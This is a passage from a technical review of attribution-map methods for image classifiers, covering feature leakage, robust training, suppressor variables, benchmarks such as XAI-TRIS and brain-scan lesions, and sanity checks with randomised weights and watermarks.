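The dynamic edit lowers the score by 33%, nearly as much as PGD training, using one cleaned image and losing 0.14 points of accuracy. But the edit and the score are closely related. The edit trains the network to respond the same way with and without the square, and the score measures how the logit changes as the strokes fade in from black. The result doesn't show whether the edited network would ignore a faint digit-like stroke on the dark part of the null block, which is what the feature-leakage hypothesis is about. Unlike adversarial training, the edit also requires someone to know which part of the image is uninformative.

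### Perceptually aligned gradients

The gradients of robust models often look like the objects in the image, so researchers call them perceptually aligned. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju note in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* that the term covers several observations. Robust gradients highlight the regions that distinguish the classes, and following them step by step can turn an image into a recognisable example of another class. SmoothGrad maps, which are gradients of a smoothed model, also look sharper than plain gradients.

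Their explanation starts by using a mask $m(x)$ of zeros and ones to split each image $x$ into a signal and a distractor. The signal is $x \odot m(x)$ and the distractor is $x \odot (1 - m(x))$, where $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The mask keeps as few pixels as possible while leaving a distractor that is statistically independent of the label. In BlockMNIST, the signal is the digit and the distractor is the square.

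The second ingredient is the data manifold, the thin, curved surface that real images occupy within the space of all arrays of pixel values. Most arrays in that space look like static. A small change such as thickening a stroke keeps an image on the surface, while adding static moves it off. For each image, a projection $P$ keeps the part of a change that runs along the surface and removes the rest.

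A model is off-manifold robust if changes that leave the surface affect its output little compared with changes in general. For random noise $u$ with off-manifold part $u_{\text{off}}$, the measure is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\big(f(x + u_{\text{off}}) - f(x)\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\big(f(x + u) - f(x)\big)^2}$$

A gradient is aligned with the manifold if little of it points off the surface, which the corresponding ratio measures:

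$$\frac{\lVert \nabla f(x) - P\,\nabla f(x) \rVert^2}{\lVert \nabla f(x) \rVert^2}$$

Their first theorem states that the two ratios are equal in the limit of very small normal noise. Suppose an image has two pixels, the data lie along the first pixel's axis, and the gradient is (3, 1). The off-manifold part of the gradient is (0, 1), so the second ratio is 1/10. Noise $(u_1, u_2)$ with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each pixel changes the output by $3u_1 + u_2$, whose mean square is 0.001. The off-manifold noise alone changes it by $u_2$, whose mean square is 0.0001, so the first ratio is also 1/10.

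The theorem translates a statement about robustness into one about gradients, but doesn't explain why a network would have either property. Both ratios stay the same if every logit doubles, so they are better than the leakage score for comparing standard and robust models.

### The gradient of an ideal classifier

The second theorem concerns the Bayes optimal classifier, which knows the exact distribution of images in each class and so makes the best possible predictions. It states that this classifier's gradient lies on the signal. If all classes are equally common, the gradient of the log-probability of class $i$ is

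$$\nabla \log p(i \mid x) = \nabla \log p(x \mid i) - \sum_j p(j \mid x)\,\nabla \log p(x \mid j)$$

The distractor is independent of the label, so the proof assumes that every class contributes the same vector $d$ on the distractor's pixels. Since the probabilities sum to 1, the right side becomes $d - d = 0$. Srinivas and colleagues conjecture that gradients look meaningful to people exactly when they lie on the signal.

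The step from independence to a common vector $d$ requires a stronger assumption than the definition of the distractor provides. In the suppressor example, where $x_1 = y - x_2$, $x_2$ counts as the distractor, but the best classifier's gradient is as large for $x_2$ as for $x_1$. The proof works if the distractor is also independent of the signal within each class.

A signal that moves causes another problem, because the mask then depends on the image. Take the ten-input data, with a single +1 or −1 in one of the first five places, and add a little normal noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. For small $\sigma$, the ideal classifier's log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio between the two class probabilities) have the gradient

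$$\nabla \log \frac{p(+1 \mid x)}{p(-1 \mid x)} \approx \frac{\text{nearest positive example} - \text{nearest negative example}}{\sigma^2}$$

If several examples are equally near, their average replaces them. For a clean input with +1 in the first place, the nearest positive example is the input itself. The nearest negative examples have −1 in one of the four empty places, at a distance of 1.41, while an example with −1 in the first place is at a distance of 2. The gradient is therefore proportional to (1, ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) on the first five inputs and zero on the rest. It is largest at the signal, but it is also nonzero at the four empty places. This leakage is smaller than in the pooled network but larger than in the network with separate units for each position.

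In BlockMNIST, the same formula gives the result the theorem predicts. For an image with a 1 on top and the square below, the nearest image of the other class should have a 0 on top and the same square below, since moving the digit would change both blocks. The difference between these two images is zero in the null block. The ideal BlockMNIST classifier should therefore have zero gradient there, and the leakage in standard models comes from how they differ from this ideal.

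### How robust training could approach the ideal

Most robust training methods don't distinguish between directions on and off the manifold, so it is surprising that they would favour one kind. Srinivas and colleagues give two arguments for why they might. The first splits a penalty on the squared size of the gradient into two parts:

$$\lVert \nabla f \rVert^2 = \lVert \nabla_{\text{on}} f \rVert^2 + \lVert \nabla_{\text{off}} f \rVert^2$$

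Shrinking the on-manifold part raises the classification loss because it makes real images harder to tell apart. Real images never vary in off-manifold directions, so the network can shrink the off-manifold part with little increase in loss. A moderate penalty should therefore remove mainly off-manifold sensitivity.

This argument is about the data manifold, whereas leakage is about the signal, a mismatch that Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge. The mismatch matters less for BlockMNIST because the square never changes shape. Any small change to the null block therefore moves the image off the data manifold, and the network can lose its sensitivity there without misclassifying any training image. The backgrounds of ordinary photographs vary, so changes to them can stay on the data manifold even if they carry no information about the label. The argument thus gives no special reason to expect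 a penalty to suppress the network's sensitivity to those changes.

The second argument is about linear models. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, makes the weight vector a weighted sum of the training images, so a perturbation perpendicular to all of those images doesn't change the output. Srinivas and colleagues add that a feature uncorrelated with the label gets a weight of zero. Suppressors are again an exception, and linear models still leak when the signal's position varies between images.

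They support these arguments with experiments on CIFAR-10. An autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, gave them an estimate of 128 on-manifold directions at each image, out of 3,072. They then trained ResNet18 networks at many levels of robustness and perturbed the images along and off the estimated manifold. The results fell into three regimes:

- Weakly robust models are accurate, but their output still reacts strongly to off-manifold noise.
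- Bayes-aligned models have become much less sensitive to off-manifold noise, while their on-manifold sensitivity and accuracy have changed little.
- Excessively robust models have also lost on-manifold sensitivity, and their accuracy falls steeply with it.

The same pattern appeared with a gradient penalty and with other ways of making the networks robust. Alignment was measured as the similarity between each gradient and the output of a diffusion model, an image generator that estimates how to change an image to make it more probable. This similarity was highest in the middle regime, which fits the limit found on small ImageNet pictures.

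*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) cites this account as a reason for building explanations on adversarially trained networks. But Srinivas and colleagues say they have no rigorous explanation of why robust training produces off-manifold robustness.

### A letter A beside the digit

A gradient's similarity to a diffusion model's output can't show that the gradient ignores the distractor, because that output covers the background as well as the object. Srinivas and colleagues therefore made a variant of BlockMNIST in which a fixed letter A replaces the square, above or below the digit at random. They added noise to either the digit or the letter and measured how much the output changed.

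A standard ResNet18 was more robust to noise on the letter (the distractor) than to noise on the digit (the signal). The difference was much larger for a ResNet18 trained with L2 PGD attacks. The test compares two responses of the same network, so the scale of the logits cancels out. The result confirms that adversarial training reduces sensitivity to the distractor relative to the signal.

The result for the standard model is compatible with leakage. Suppose the gradient in the letter's block is half as long as in the digit's block. Small random noise on the letter then changes the output half as much as equal noise on the digit, so the network is more robust to noise on the letter. But an attribution map would still clearly show the letter's block.

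### The disagreement about gradient penalties

Srinivas and colleagues say that networks trained with a gradient penalty have aligned gradients, but Yang and colleagues found that such a penalty barely affects leakage. The results differ partly because the two groups measured different things. The letter-A test included only a standard network and an adversarially trained one. The evidence for gradient penalties comes from CIFAR-10, where nobody had marked which pixels were uninformative.

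In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba correlated gradient maps with edge strength in ImageNet photographs. The correlation was −0.45 for a standard network and +0.56 for both an adversarially trained network and one trained with a gradient penalty. But a gradient that followed edges would also highlight the square in BlockMNIST, because the square consists entirely of edges.

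The penalties also differ. Srinivas and colleagues penalise the squared norm of the gradient of the classifier's output, Yang and colleagues use the gradient norm of the labelled class's logit, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues use the L1 norm of the loss gradient. A network can respond differently to each. For example, it can satisfy a penalty on the labelled class's logit by making that logit flat and letting the others vary, which leaves the probabilities sensitive to the image.

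The type of unit may matter too. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained ResNet50 networks on ImageNet with the same penalty but different units. With ReLU, accuracy was 16.94% on clean images and 6.82% under attack. With GeLU, a smooth alternative, it was 60.34% and 30.00%, about the same as with adversarial training. They attribute ReLU's low accuracy to its sharp bends, which make a gradient penalty hard to minimise.

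Yang and colleagues tested smooth units and a gradient penalty on BlockMNIST separately but not together, and the combination might reduce leakage more than either did alone. The penalty made their ResNet-18 much harder to attack but left leakage almost unchanged, so poor optimisation can't fully explain why the leakage persisted. To settle the question, someone could train networks on BlockMNIST at several gradient-penalty strengths and measure the null block's share of the plain gradient.

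### What robust training costs

Adversarial training hardly lowered accuracy on BlockMNIST, but the drop is much larger on photographs. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared published ImageNet models and found accuracies of 76.35% for a standard ResNet-50 and 63.99% for a robust one. For the larger and more recent Swin-L, the figures were 86.13% and 78.53%. Adversarial training also took about four times as long per batch as standard training, and their gradient penalty took about two and a half times as long.

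Robust models can also rely more on the background. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, distinguish core features, which determine the label, from spurious ones, which only correlate with it. In a linear model with weights $\theta$, an attack with budget $\varepsilon$ can increase the absolute error by $\varepsilon \lVert \theta \rVert_q$, where $q$ is 2 for L2 attacks and 1 for L-infinity attacks.

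Suppose a spurious feature is an exact copy of a core feature. The weights (1, 0) and (½, ½) then give the same predictions, but their L2 norms are 1 and 0.71. The smaller norm makes the model more resistant to L2 attacks, so L2 adversarial training favours spreading the weight over both features. The L1 norm is 1 in both cases, so L-infinity training favours neither. But if the spurious feature is three times the core feature, a weight of ⅓ on it alone gives the same predictions and lowers the L1 norm to ⅓, so L-infinity training favours using the spurious feature.

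Moayeri and colleagues tested these predictions on 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks, ten trained with L2 attacks and ten with L-infinity attacks. They used pictures in which the object appears on a new background, taken from either the same class or a random one. The drop in accuracy from same-class to random-class backgrounds shows how much a network relies on the background. Nine of the L2 models and five of the L-infinity models had a larger drop than the standard networks. For a ResNet50 trained with an L2 budget of 5, accuracy fell by 18.9% of its original value, compared with 9.7% for the standard ResNet50.

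This doesn't contradict the BlockMNIST results, because the backgrounds in these photographs are correlated with the label and the square isn't. Adversarial training can make a network ignore an uninformative region and rely more on a spurious one. If a robust model's map highlights the background of a photograph, the map may be correct. Someone who replaces a standard model with a robust one to get clearer maps gets explanations of the new model, which may classify images for different reasons.

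The size of this effect depends on the data. *Corner Cases* (2025) cites research that found that training data influences reliance on spurious features more than the training method does. Yang and colleagues' results for gradient penalties also differ between datasets. On photographs of celebrities, where hair colour correlates with gender, the input-gradient penalty raised accuracy for the worst-classified group from 49.90% to 82.66%. On birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, it lowered worst-group accuracy from 62.90% to 58.18%. Their own penalty raised worst-group accuracy to 85.62% on the celebrities, but to 63.78% on the birds, less than one point above the standard model.

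## Tetromino shapes in correlated noise: pixels that help without being informative

Unlike the square in BlockMNIST, suppressors improve a classifier's predictions, because the classifier can use them to subtract noise from the informative pixels. Researchers therefore disagree about whether an attribution map that credits suppressors is wrong.

### Two features that share noise

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyse a small problem with one suppressor. The label $z$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the classifier sees two features:

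$$x_1 = z + \eta_1, \qquad x_2 = \eta_2$$

The noise terms follow a normal distribution with mean zero, standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, and correlation $c$. The first feature is the label plus noise, and the second is only noise. The second is independent of the label, so a classifier given only this feature would be right half the time.

If $c$ isn't zero, $x_2$ reveals something about the noise in $x_1$. The best estimate of $\eta_1$ is $x_2$ times the covariance of the two noise terms, divided by the variance of $x_2$. That comes to $(c s_1/s_2)\,x_2$, and a classifier can subtract it:

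$$x_1 - \frac{c s_1}{s_2}\,x_2 = z + \Big(\eta_1 - \frac{c s_1}{s_2}\,\eta_2\Big)$$

The noise that remains has variance $s_1^2(1 - c^2)$, which is less than the original $s_1^2$.

The general formula for the optimal classifier gives the same weights. When two equally common classes are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the best weights are $\Sigma^{-1}$ times the difference between the class means. Here the means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so

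$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} \propto \begin{pmatrix}s_2^2\\-c s_1 s_2\end{pmatrix} \propto \begin{pmatrix}1\\-c s_1/s_2\end{pmatrix}$$

With variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the weights are proportional to (1, −1.012), so the uninformative feature gets a slightly larger absolute weight than the informative one. Using both features reduces the noise variance from 0.8 to 0.288 and raises accuracy from 86.8% with $x_1$ alone to 96.9%. Wilming and colleagues also give a case with variances of 1 and 0.15 and a correlation of −0.8, in which the suppressor gets more than twice the weight of the informative feature.

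The gradient of a linear function is its weight vector, which here is (1, −1.012) for every input, so SmoothGrad doesn't change it. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives $x_2$ a score of −1.012 times its value. Only a less accurate classifier would have a zero gradient for $x_2$. Crediting $x_2$ is a different error from feature leakage, which an ideal BlockMNIST classifier should avoid.

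Adversarial training should reduce a suppressor's weight without removing it, because an attacker can exploit that weight too. If the attacker can change each feature by up to 0.3, the most robust linear classifier has weights proportional to (1, −0.58) and classifies 94.7% of unaltered inputs correctly. The suppressor benchmarks used only standard models, so nobody has checked this on their images.

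### Methods that use the data's correlations

Wilming and colleagues derived formulas for many other attribution methods, and most of these methods also credit $x_2$. One is LIME, which fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs near one input and reports the linear model's weights. Another is the usual form of SHAP, which divides the output among the features by averaging each feature's contribution over all combinations of the others.

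The methods that gave $x_2$ a score of zero all use the correlations in the data. The simplest is Pattern, which Haufe and others proposed in 2014 for linear models. It scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. In the numerical example, the covariance is 1.288 for $x_1$ and exactly zero for $x_2$, because the subtraction removes the part of the output that varied with $x_2$.

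That zero depends on the classifier having the optimal weights. Suppose another classifier uses only $x_1$. Its output still contains $\eta_1$, so the output's covariance is 0.506 with $x_2$ and 1.8 with $x_1$. Pattern therefore credits $x_2$, which has no association with the label and which the model ignores, whereas the gradient correctly gives it zero.

### Hiding shapes in smoothed noise

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, built image datasets to test whether suppressors also cause errors in nonlinear networks. Each dataset has 40,000 greyscale images of 64 by 64 pixels. The label depends on tetrominoes, shapes made of four equal squares, one resembling a T and the other an L. There are four tasks:

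- In the linear task, a T near the top left means class 0 and an L near the bottom right means class 1.
- The multiplicative task uses the same positions, but the shape scales the brightness of the background instead of adding to it.
- In the moving-shape task, a thinner T or L appears anywhere in the image, in any of four orientations.
- In the XOR task, every image contains both shapes in fixed positions. In class 0 they are both bright or both dark, and in class 1 one is bright and the other dark.

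In every task except the multiplicative one, each image is $\alpha$ times the shape plus $1-\alpha$ times the background. The shapes and backgrounds are first scaled so that all the shapes together have the same total strength as all the backgrounds. The background is white noise (independent random pixels), white noise blurred with a Gaussian filter, or an ImageNet photograph.

In white noise, a pixel outside the shape carries no information about the noise inside it. Blurring spreads each random value over its surroundings, so nearby pixels become correlated. With a filter standard deviation of 10 pixels, the noise in two pixels a distance $d$ apart has a correlation of about $e^{-d^2/400}$, which is 0.78 for a background pixel 10 pixels from a pixel in the shape. For a classifier given only these two pixels, this is the two-feature problem with $s_1 = s_2$ and $c = 0.78$. The best weights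 would be (1, −0.78), and the subtraction would remove 61% of the noise variance.

The accuracies suggest that the models learned to subtract noise. In the linear task, a linear classifier reached 89.7% accuracy on white noise with $\alpha = 0.03$ and 100.0% on blurred noise, even though the shapes there were fainter ($\alpha = 0.02$).

### How the maps scored

Clark and colleagues trained a linear classifier, an MLP and a convolutional network, using the linear classifier only for the linear task. They tested 16 attribution methods, including plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation, LRP, LIME and several versions of SHAP. For comparison, they scored four maps that don't depend on any model: random numbers, the image itself, and the outputs of two edge filters, Sobel and Laplace. They scored maps only for test images that the networks classified correctly.

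The correct answer is the set of pixels in the shapes. In the linear and multiplicative tasks it covers both positions, because the absence of one shape is as informative as the presence of the other. Importance mass accuracy (IMA) is the share of all attribution, in absolute value, that falls on these pixels:

$$\mathrm{IMA} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{shapes}} |s_i|}{\sum_i |s_i|}$$

A map that credits only part of a shape can still score a perfect 1, which is fair because a network may need only part of it. The other main measure uses the earth mover's distance (EMD), the least work needed to move the attribution until it matches the correct answer. Clark and colleagues divide this distance by the largest distance between two pixels, about 89, and subtract the result from 1.

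EMD penalizes near misses only slightly. If 40% of the attribution lies 10 pixels from where it should be and the rest is in place, the IMA is 0.6 but the EMD score is 0.955. Many useful suppressors lie close to the shape, so attribution to them should lower IMA more than EMD. The largest drop from white to blurred noise was indeed in IMA, in the moving-shape task. Because the shapes in that task can appear anywhere, feature leakage could also spread attribution over the background, but it could do so with either kind of noise.

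Scores were lower on blurred noise than on white noise in most settings. Clark and colleagues attribute this to suppressors, but their comparison is confounded because they chose $\alpha$ separately for each background, and shapes in blurred noise were often fainter. In the moving-shape task, $\alpha$ was 0.575 for white noise and 0.375 for blurred noise. Fainter shapes could be harder to locate even without suppressors.

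*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) avoided this confound by fixing $\alpha$ at 0.2 in a small version of the XOR task and gradually replacing white noise with blurred noise. As the proportion of blurred noise rose, the maps got worse for every method except the paper's own, which was designed to handle suppressors. This is better evidence that correlations in the background cause the errors.

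No method was best across all the tasks in XAI-TRIS. The quality of the maps also depended on the network. In the moving-shape task, the convolutional network's maps were much better than the MLP's, although both networks were accurate. PatternNet, which extends Pattern to deep networks, did well in the linear task but worse when shapes moved. It did best in the XOR task, where it could simply reproduce the two shapes because both are in every image.

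The Laplace filter, a fixed formula that responds to sudden changes in brightness, beat nearly all the attribution methods on blurred noise in the moving-shape and XOR tasks, without any access to the network. Blurred noise favors the filter because the shape's outline stands out against a background with no sharp edges. Even so, the methods it beat put more of their scores in the wrong place than the filter did.

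### Artificial lesions in brain scans

Tetrominoes in noise look little like the images for which doctors would use attribution maps. In *Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification*, Oliveira, Clark and colleagues (2023) therefore added artificial lesions to magnetic resonance images of healthy brains from about 1,000 adults aged 22 to 37. Each image has three to five lesions, which are bright spots at random places in the brain, and the network has to decide whether they are round or irregular.

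Oliveira and colleagues defined the two classes by compactness, $4\pi A/p^2$, where $A$ is a lesion's area and $p$ its perimeter. A circle scores 1, and a rectangle eight times as long as it is wide scores 0.31. Round lesions score above 0.8 and irregular ones below 0.4. They chose this distinction, which doctors don't use to diagnose disease, because the more natural task, telling healthy brains from damaged ones, has no obvious correct map for a healthy brain.

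Brain tissue varies smoothly in places, so pixels around a lesion could help a network estimate and subtract the tissue brightness within it. Oliveira and colleagues say that suppressors may arise this way, but they didn't isolate the effect, because they varied the networks' earlier training rather than the background. They started with VGG-16 networks trained either on ImageNet photographs or to tell male from female brain scans, then retrained anywhere from one block of layers to the whole network on the lesion task.

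A map's score was the share of its top-ranked pixels that lay in the lesions, with as many pixels selected as there were lesion pixels. On 2,371 images that all the networks classified correctly, scores ranged from very good to very poor, so a doctor who saw a correct diagnosis could not assume that its map was right.

Networks pretrained on ImageNet photographs were more accurate, but their maps often showed more of the brain's structure outside the lesions, especially with deconvolution and guided backpropagation. Among networks with similar accuracy, those pretrained on brain scans had better maps for every attribution method. So features learned from unrelated images may also cause misplaced attribution, and not all of it is due to suppressors.

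### Whether suppressors should count as important

Haufe and colleagues require, at minimum, that only features associated with the label count as important. They call this the statistical association property and describe it as necessary but not sufficient, since a map that marks nothing as important would also satisfy it. Haufe also co-wrote the two-feature analysis and both benchmarks, so most of the evidence comes from one side of the dispute, although anyone can check the derivation.

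In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) make their best argument about what people do with the maps. They describe a disease that is equally common in men and women, and a physiological marker whose normal level differs between the sexes. If the marker is measured with a blood test, for example, a good model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex, so an attribution method credits sex. A clinician could then easily and wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of the disease.

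The same problem arises when people use maps to choose an intervention. Changing a suppressor can change the model's output but not the condition the model predicts. An auditor who finds that a hiring model gives weight to sex also can't tell from the map whether the model uses sex as evidence about job performance or to remove a bias from another feature.

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed an axiom called sensitivity, which expresses a version of the opposing view that a map should describe the model. If an input and its baseline differ in only one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero score. In the numerical example, the input (1, 0.5) gives an output of 0.494 and the baseline (1, 0) gives 1. They differ only in $x_2$, so the axiom requires a nonzero score for $x_2$. The association criterion doesn't allow $x_2$ to be called important, so no method can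 satisfy both requirements for this classifier.

Janzing, Minorics and Bloebaum also take this side, at least in their choice of method. Wilming and colleagues report that the three argued in 2020 for computing SHAP scores without conditioning on the correlations between features. In the two-feature problem, this version gives $x_2$ a score equal to its weight times its value.

An engineer has good reason to want such a map. Suppose $x_2$ comes from a sensor. If the sensor fails and always reports zero, accuracy drops from 96.9% to 86.8%. If it reports unrelated noise of the usual strength, accuracy drops to 80.9%, which is worse than if the classifier had never used the sensor. A map that gave $x_2$ no credit would hide this weakness. Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer may want to find every feature a model uses, for example to remove the unused ones, but say that no single explanation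 can serve developers, doctors and regulators alike.

The association criterion also has trouble with features that matter only in combination. In the XOR task, each shape is bright in half the images of either class and dark in the other half, so no single pixel is associated with the label. Taken literally, the criterion would mean that no pixel should get credit. Clark and colleagues nevertheless treat both shapes as the correct answer and say that this matches the criterion, but it doesn't when the criterion is applied to individual pixels.

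One could repair the criterion by applying it to groups of features. A feature would count as important if it belongs to a group that is associated with the label and contains no smaller group that is also associated with it. In the XOR task, a pixel from the T and a pixel from the L form such a group. In the two-feature problem, $x_1$ is associated with the label by itself, so $x_2$ still doesn't count as important.

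### Why faithfulness scores favour crediting suppressors

Researchers often try to settle such questions with removal tests, also called faithfulness tests. Removing $x_2$ from the optimal classifier lowers its accuracy by 10 percentage points, so a map that scores $x_2$ at zero looks unfaithful and one that credits it looks better. Wilming and colleagues derive the same result for pixel flipping, a removal test, using squared error instead of accuracy.

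Retraining doesn't solve the problem, since the best classifier that uses only $x_1$ also reaches just 86.8%. Haufe and colleagues count ROAR and ROAD among the faithfulness tests with this limitation. The tests work for the engineer with the unreliable sensor, because the model does need $x_2$. But they can't show whether $x_2$ is a sign of disease, so a high faithfulness score isn't evidence that a doctor can read the map as showing signs of disease.

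### Correcting the maps of nonlinear networks

Gjølbye and colleagues call their method PatternLocal. It extends Pattern to nonlinear networks by applying it separately around each image:

1. It describes the image by a smaller set of features $h(x)$, such as the brightness of small patches, or keeps the individual pixels.
2. LIME or a similar method fits a linear model with weights $w$ to the network's behaviour near the image.
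3. The method computes this linear model's output, $\tilde y = w \cdot h(x)$, for the training images, and gives more weight to images similar to the one it is explaining.
4. It scores each feature by its weighted covariance with $\tilde y$:

$$a = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(h(x), \tilde y\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde y) + \lambda}$$

The constant $\lambda$ keeps the scores stable when few similar images are available. Gjølbye and colleagues use $\tilde y$ instead of the true label because scores computed from the true label would explain the task rather than the network.

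The PatternLocal paper illustrates the method with three features, $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and $x_3 = d$, where $s_1$, $s_2$ and $d$ are independent. The label is the sign of $s_1 s_2$, so the first two features matter in combination and $x_3$ is a suppressor. The function $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$ equals $s_1 s_2$ and classifies perfectly. Its gradient is $(s_2,\ s_1,\ s_1 - s_2)$. If $s_1 = 2$ and $s_2 = -1$, the gradient is (−1, 2, 3), and the suppressor gets the largest score. PatternLocal changes the scores to (−1, 2, 0), up to a constant factor.

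The published proof of that zero uses the covariances of the whole dataset, but giving more weight to similar inputs changes those covariances. If $s_1$, $s_2$ and $d$ have variance 1 and the weights follow a Gaussian curve with a standard deviation of 1 around the input, the scores are proportional to (−0.25, 0.75, 0.5). As the curve narrows, the scores approach the original gradient. The method therefore has to compromise between describing the network near one image and removing suppressors.

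On XAI-TRIS, PatternLocal clearly beat the other methods in the XOR task and in the moving-shape task with white noise. When the shapes moved in blurred noise, it beat the other attribution methods, but the edge filters did as well or better.

The results on brain scans were weaker. Gjølbye and colleagues used a convolutional network and divided each image into patches. They report the earth mover's distance itself and the share of attribution outside the lesions, and lower is better for both. They evaluated the complete maps first, then only the parts with a score above 0.9 out of a maximum of 1.

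| Method | Distance, whole map | Share outside lesions, whole map | Distance, top scores | Share outside lesions, top scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 96.9% | 0.102 | 82.7% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 97.1% | 0.196 | 97.6% |
| Plain gradient | 0.124 | 93.3% | 0.171 | 80.4% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 89.4% | 0.166 | 53.8% |
| Laplace filter | 0.131 | 95.6% | 0.185 | 100.0% |

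For whole maps, PatternLocal did worse than the gradient methods and even the Laplace filter. For the top scores, it had the shortest distance, but Integrated Gradients put much less attribution outside the lesions. The Integrated Gradients results varied greatly between images, however. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods on both datasets. PatternLocal's weaker results are partly due to its patches, because a patch that overlaps the edge of a lesion also credits healthy tissue.

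The comparison may also make PatternLocal look better than it is. For each setting, Gjølbye and colleagues ran 200 trials to find the parameters that brought the maps closest to the correct answers on a separate set of images. PatternLocal had four adjustable parameters, LIME had one and the plain gradient had none. Someone explaining real scans wouldn't have the correct answers, so they couldn't tune the method this way.

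PatternLocal also needs training images that resemble the image being explained and are aligned with it. Brain scans show the same anatomy in roughly the same place, but in ordinary photographs a given patch may contain a face in one image and sky in the next, so its covariance with the output means little. Like Pattern, PatternLocal can credit a feature the network ignores if that feature varies with one the network uses.

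## Watermarks on cats and dogs: maps that follow brightness and edges

In some of the tetromino and brain-scan tests, a simple edge filter beat attribution methods that had access to the network. Much of a map's structure may therefore come from the image itself, regardless of what the network has learned. Researchers have tested this by replacing learned weights with random ones and, in 2026, by training networks for which the same watermark meant different things.

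### Maps of networks with random weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) randomised the weights of trained networks layer by layer, starting at the output. A map that explains what a network has learned should look very different once the learning is gone. Plain gradient maps changed, as did maps from Grad-CAM, a coarser method that works from the last convolutional layer. Maps from guided backpropagation stayed almost the same even with random weights in every layer, and they closely resembled the output of an edge detector.

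Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. In maps of absolute values, a bird was still recognisable after several blocks of layers were randomised. When the maps kept their signs, their rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. To see why the bird stayed recognisable, Adebayo and colleagues multiplied images by random numbers instead of gradients. The products still showed the image's structure, especially for MNIST digits, because a black background stays at zero whatever the multiplier.

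Plain gradients can also trace edges when the network is untrained. Suppose a network adds up $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_i - x_{i+1})$ along a row of pixels with values 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9. Every unit is active except the one that compares the last dark pixel with the first bright one. The derivative is 1 inside both the dark and bright stretches, but −1 at the last dark pixel and 2 at the first bright one. Adebayo and colleagues derive the same effect for a small convolutional network. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are active, and that pattern is constant in uniform areas and changes at edges.

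### Objections to the randomisation test

A map that changes little under randomisation may still depend on the network. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that MNIST and ImageNet images usually contain one centred object. A random network may respond to that object too, so the maps of random and trained networks can look alike even if the method works.

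They therefore built tasks with two objects. In one task, each image contained two small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, in random order, and only the photograph from the first group of classes determined the label. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both highlighted the espresso for a trained ResNet18 and both photographs for one with random weights.

This seems to conflict with BlockMNIST, where the maps for standard models also highlighted the half without the digit. Yona and Greenfeld's evidence is weaker because they show example maps and don't measure where the scores fall. The difference between the tasks could also matter. The square in BlockMNIST never changes, so a network can be sensitive to it without hurting its predictions, whereas a varying photograph of a baboon would disturb the predictions of a network that responded to it.

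Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to how similarity was measured. One of the 2018 similarity measures is close to zero for two maps of unrelated noise, so methods that produce noisy maps, as gradients do, pass automatically. They also argue that randomising only the top layers should leave some of a map unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to a lake's smooth surface, no weights above them can make the lake affect the output. When they covered image patches in order of importance, guided backpropagation and several LRP variants predicted the network's output better than plain gradients did.

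The argument about lower layers doesn't explain why guided backpropagation's maps looked much the same when every layer was random. But people rarely need to explain a random network, and a better test would compare networks that all work well but have learned different things.

### Three networks and one watermark

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, from the group behind XAI-TRIS, ran such a test with 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They put a pale, translucent logo with text in a fixed place near the top of some images, and made three training sets:

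- In the confounded set, 80% of dogs and 20% of cats have the watermark, so it is a clue to the label.
- In the balanced set, half of each class has it, so it says nothing about the label.
- In the no-watermark set, no image has it.

They chose a watermark because of a well-known case from 2019, in which Lapuschkin and others used LRP on a classifier that distinguished horses from cars. The maps highlighted a photographer's watermark that occurred mostly in one class. Many people took this as proof that attribution maps can reveal a network's shortcuts, but nobody had checked whether the maps would also have highlighted a watermark that carried no information about the class.

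Clark and colleagues trained convolutional networks on each set and tested them on all three kinds of image. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a random dog image gets a higher "dog" score than a random cat image. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Training set | Confounded test images | Balanced test images | Test images without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
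| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermark | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The confounded networks used the watermark, because their score falls from 0.92 to 0.79 once it no longer goes with dogs. They do better on images with no watermarks, probably because the missing watermark pushes every image towards "cat" and mostly preserves the ranking of cats and dogs. The balanced networks score the same on every test set.

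### What each explanation predicts

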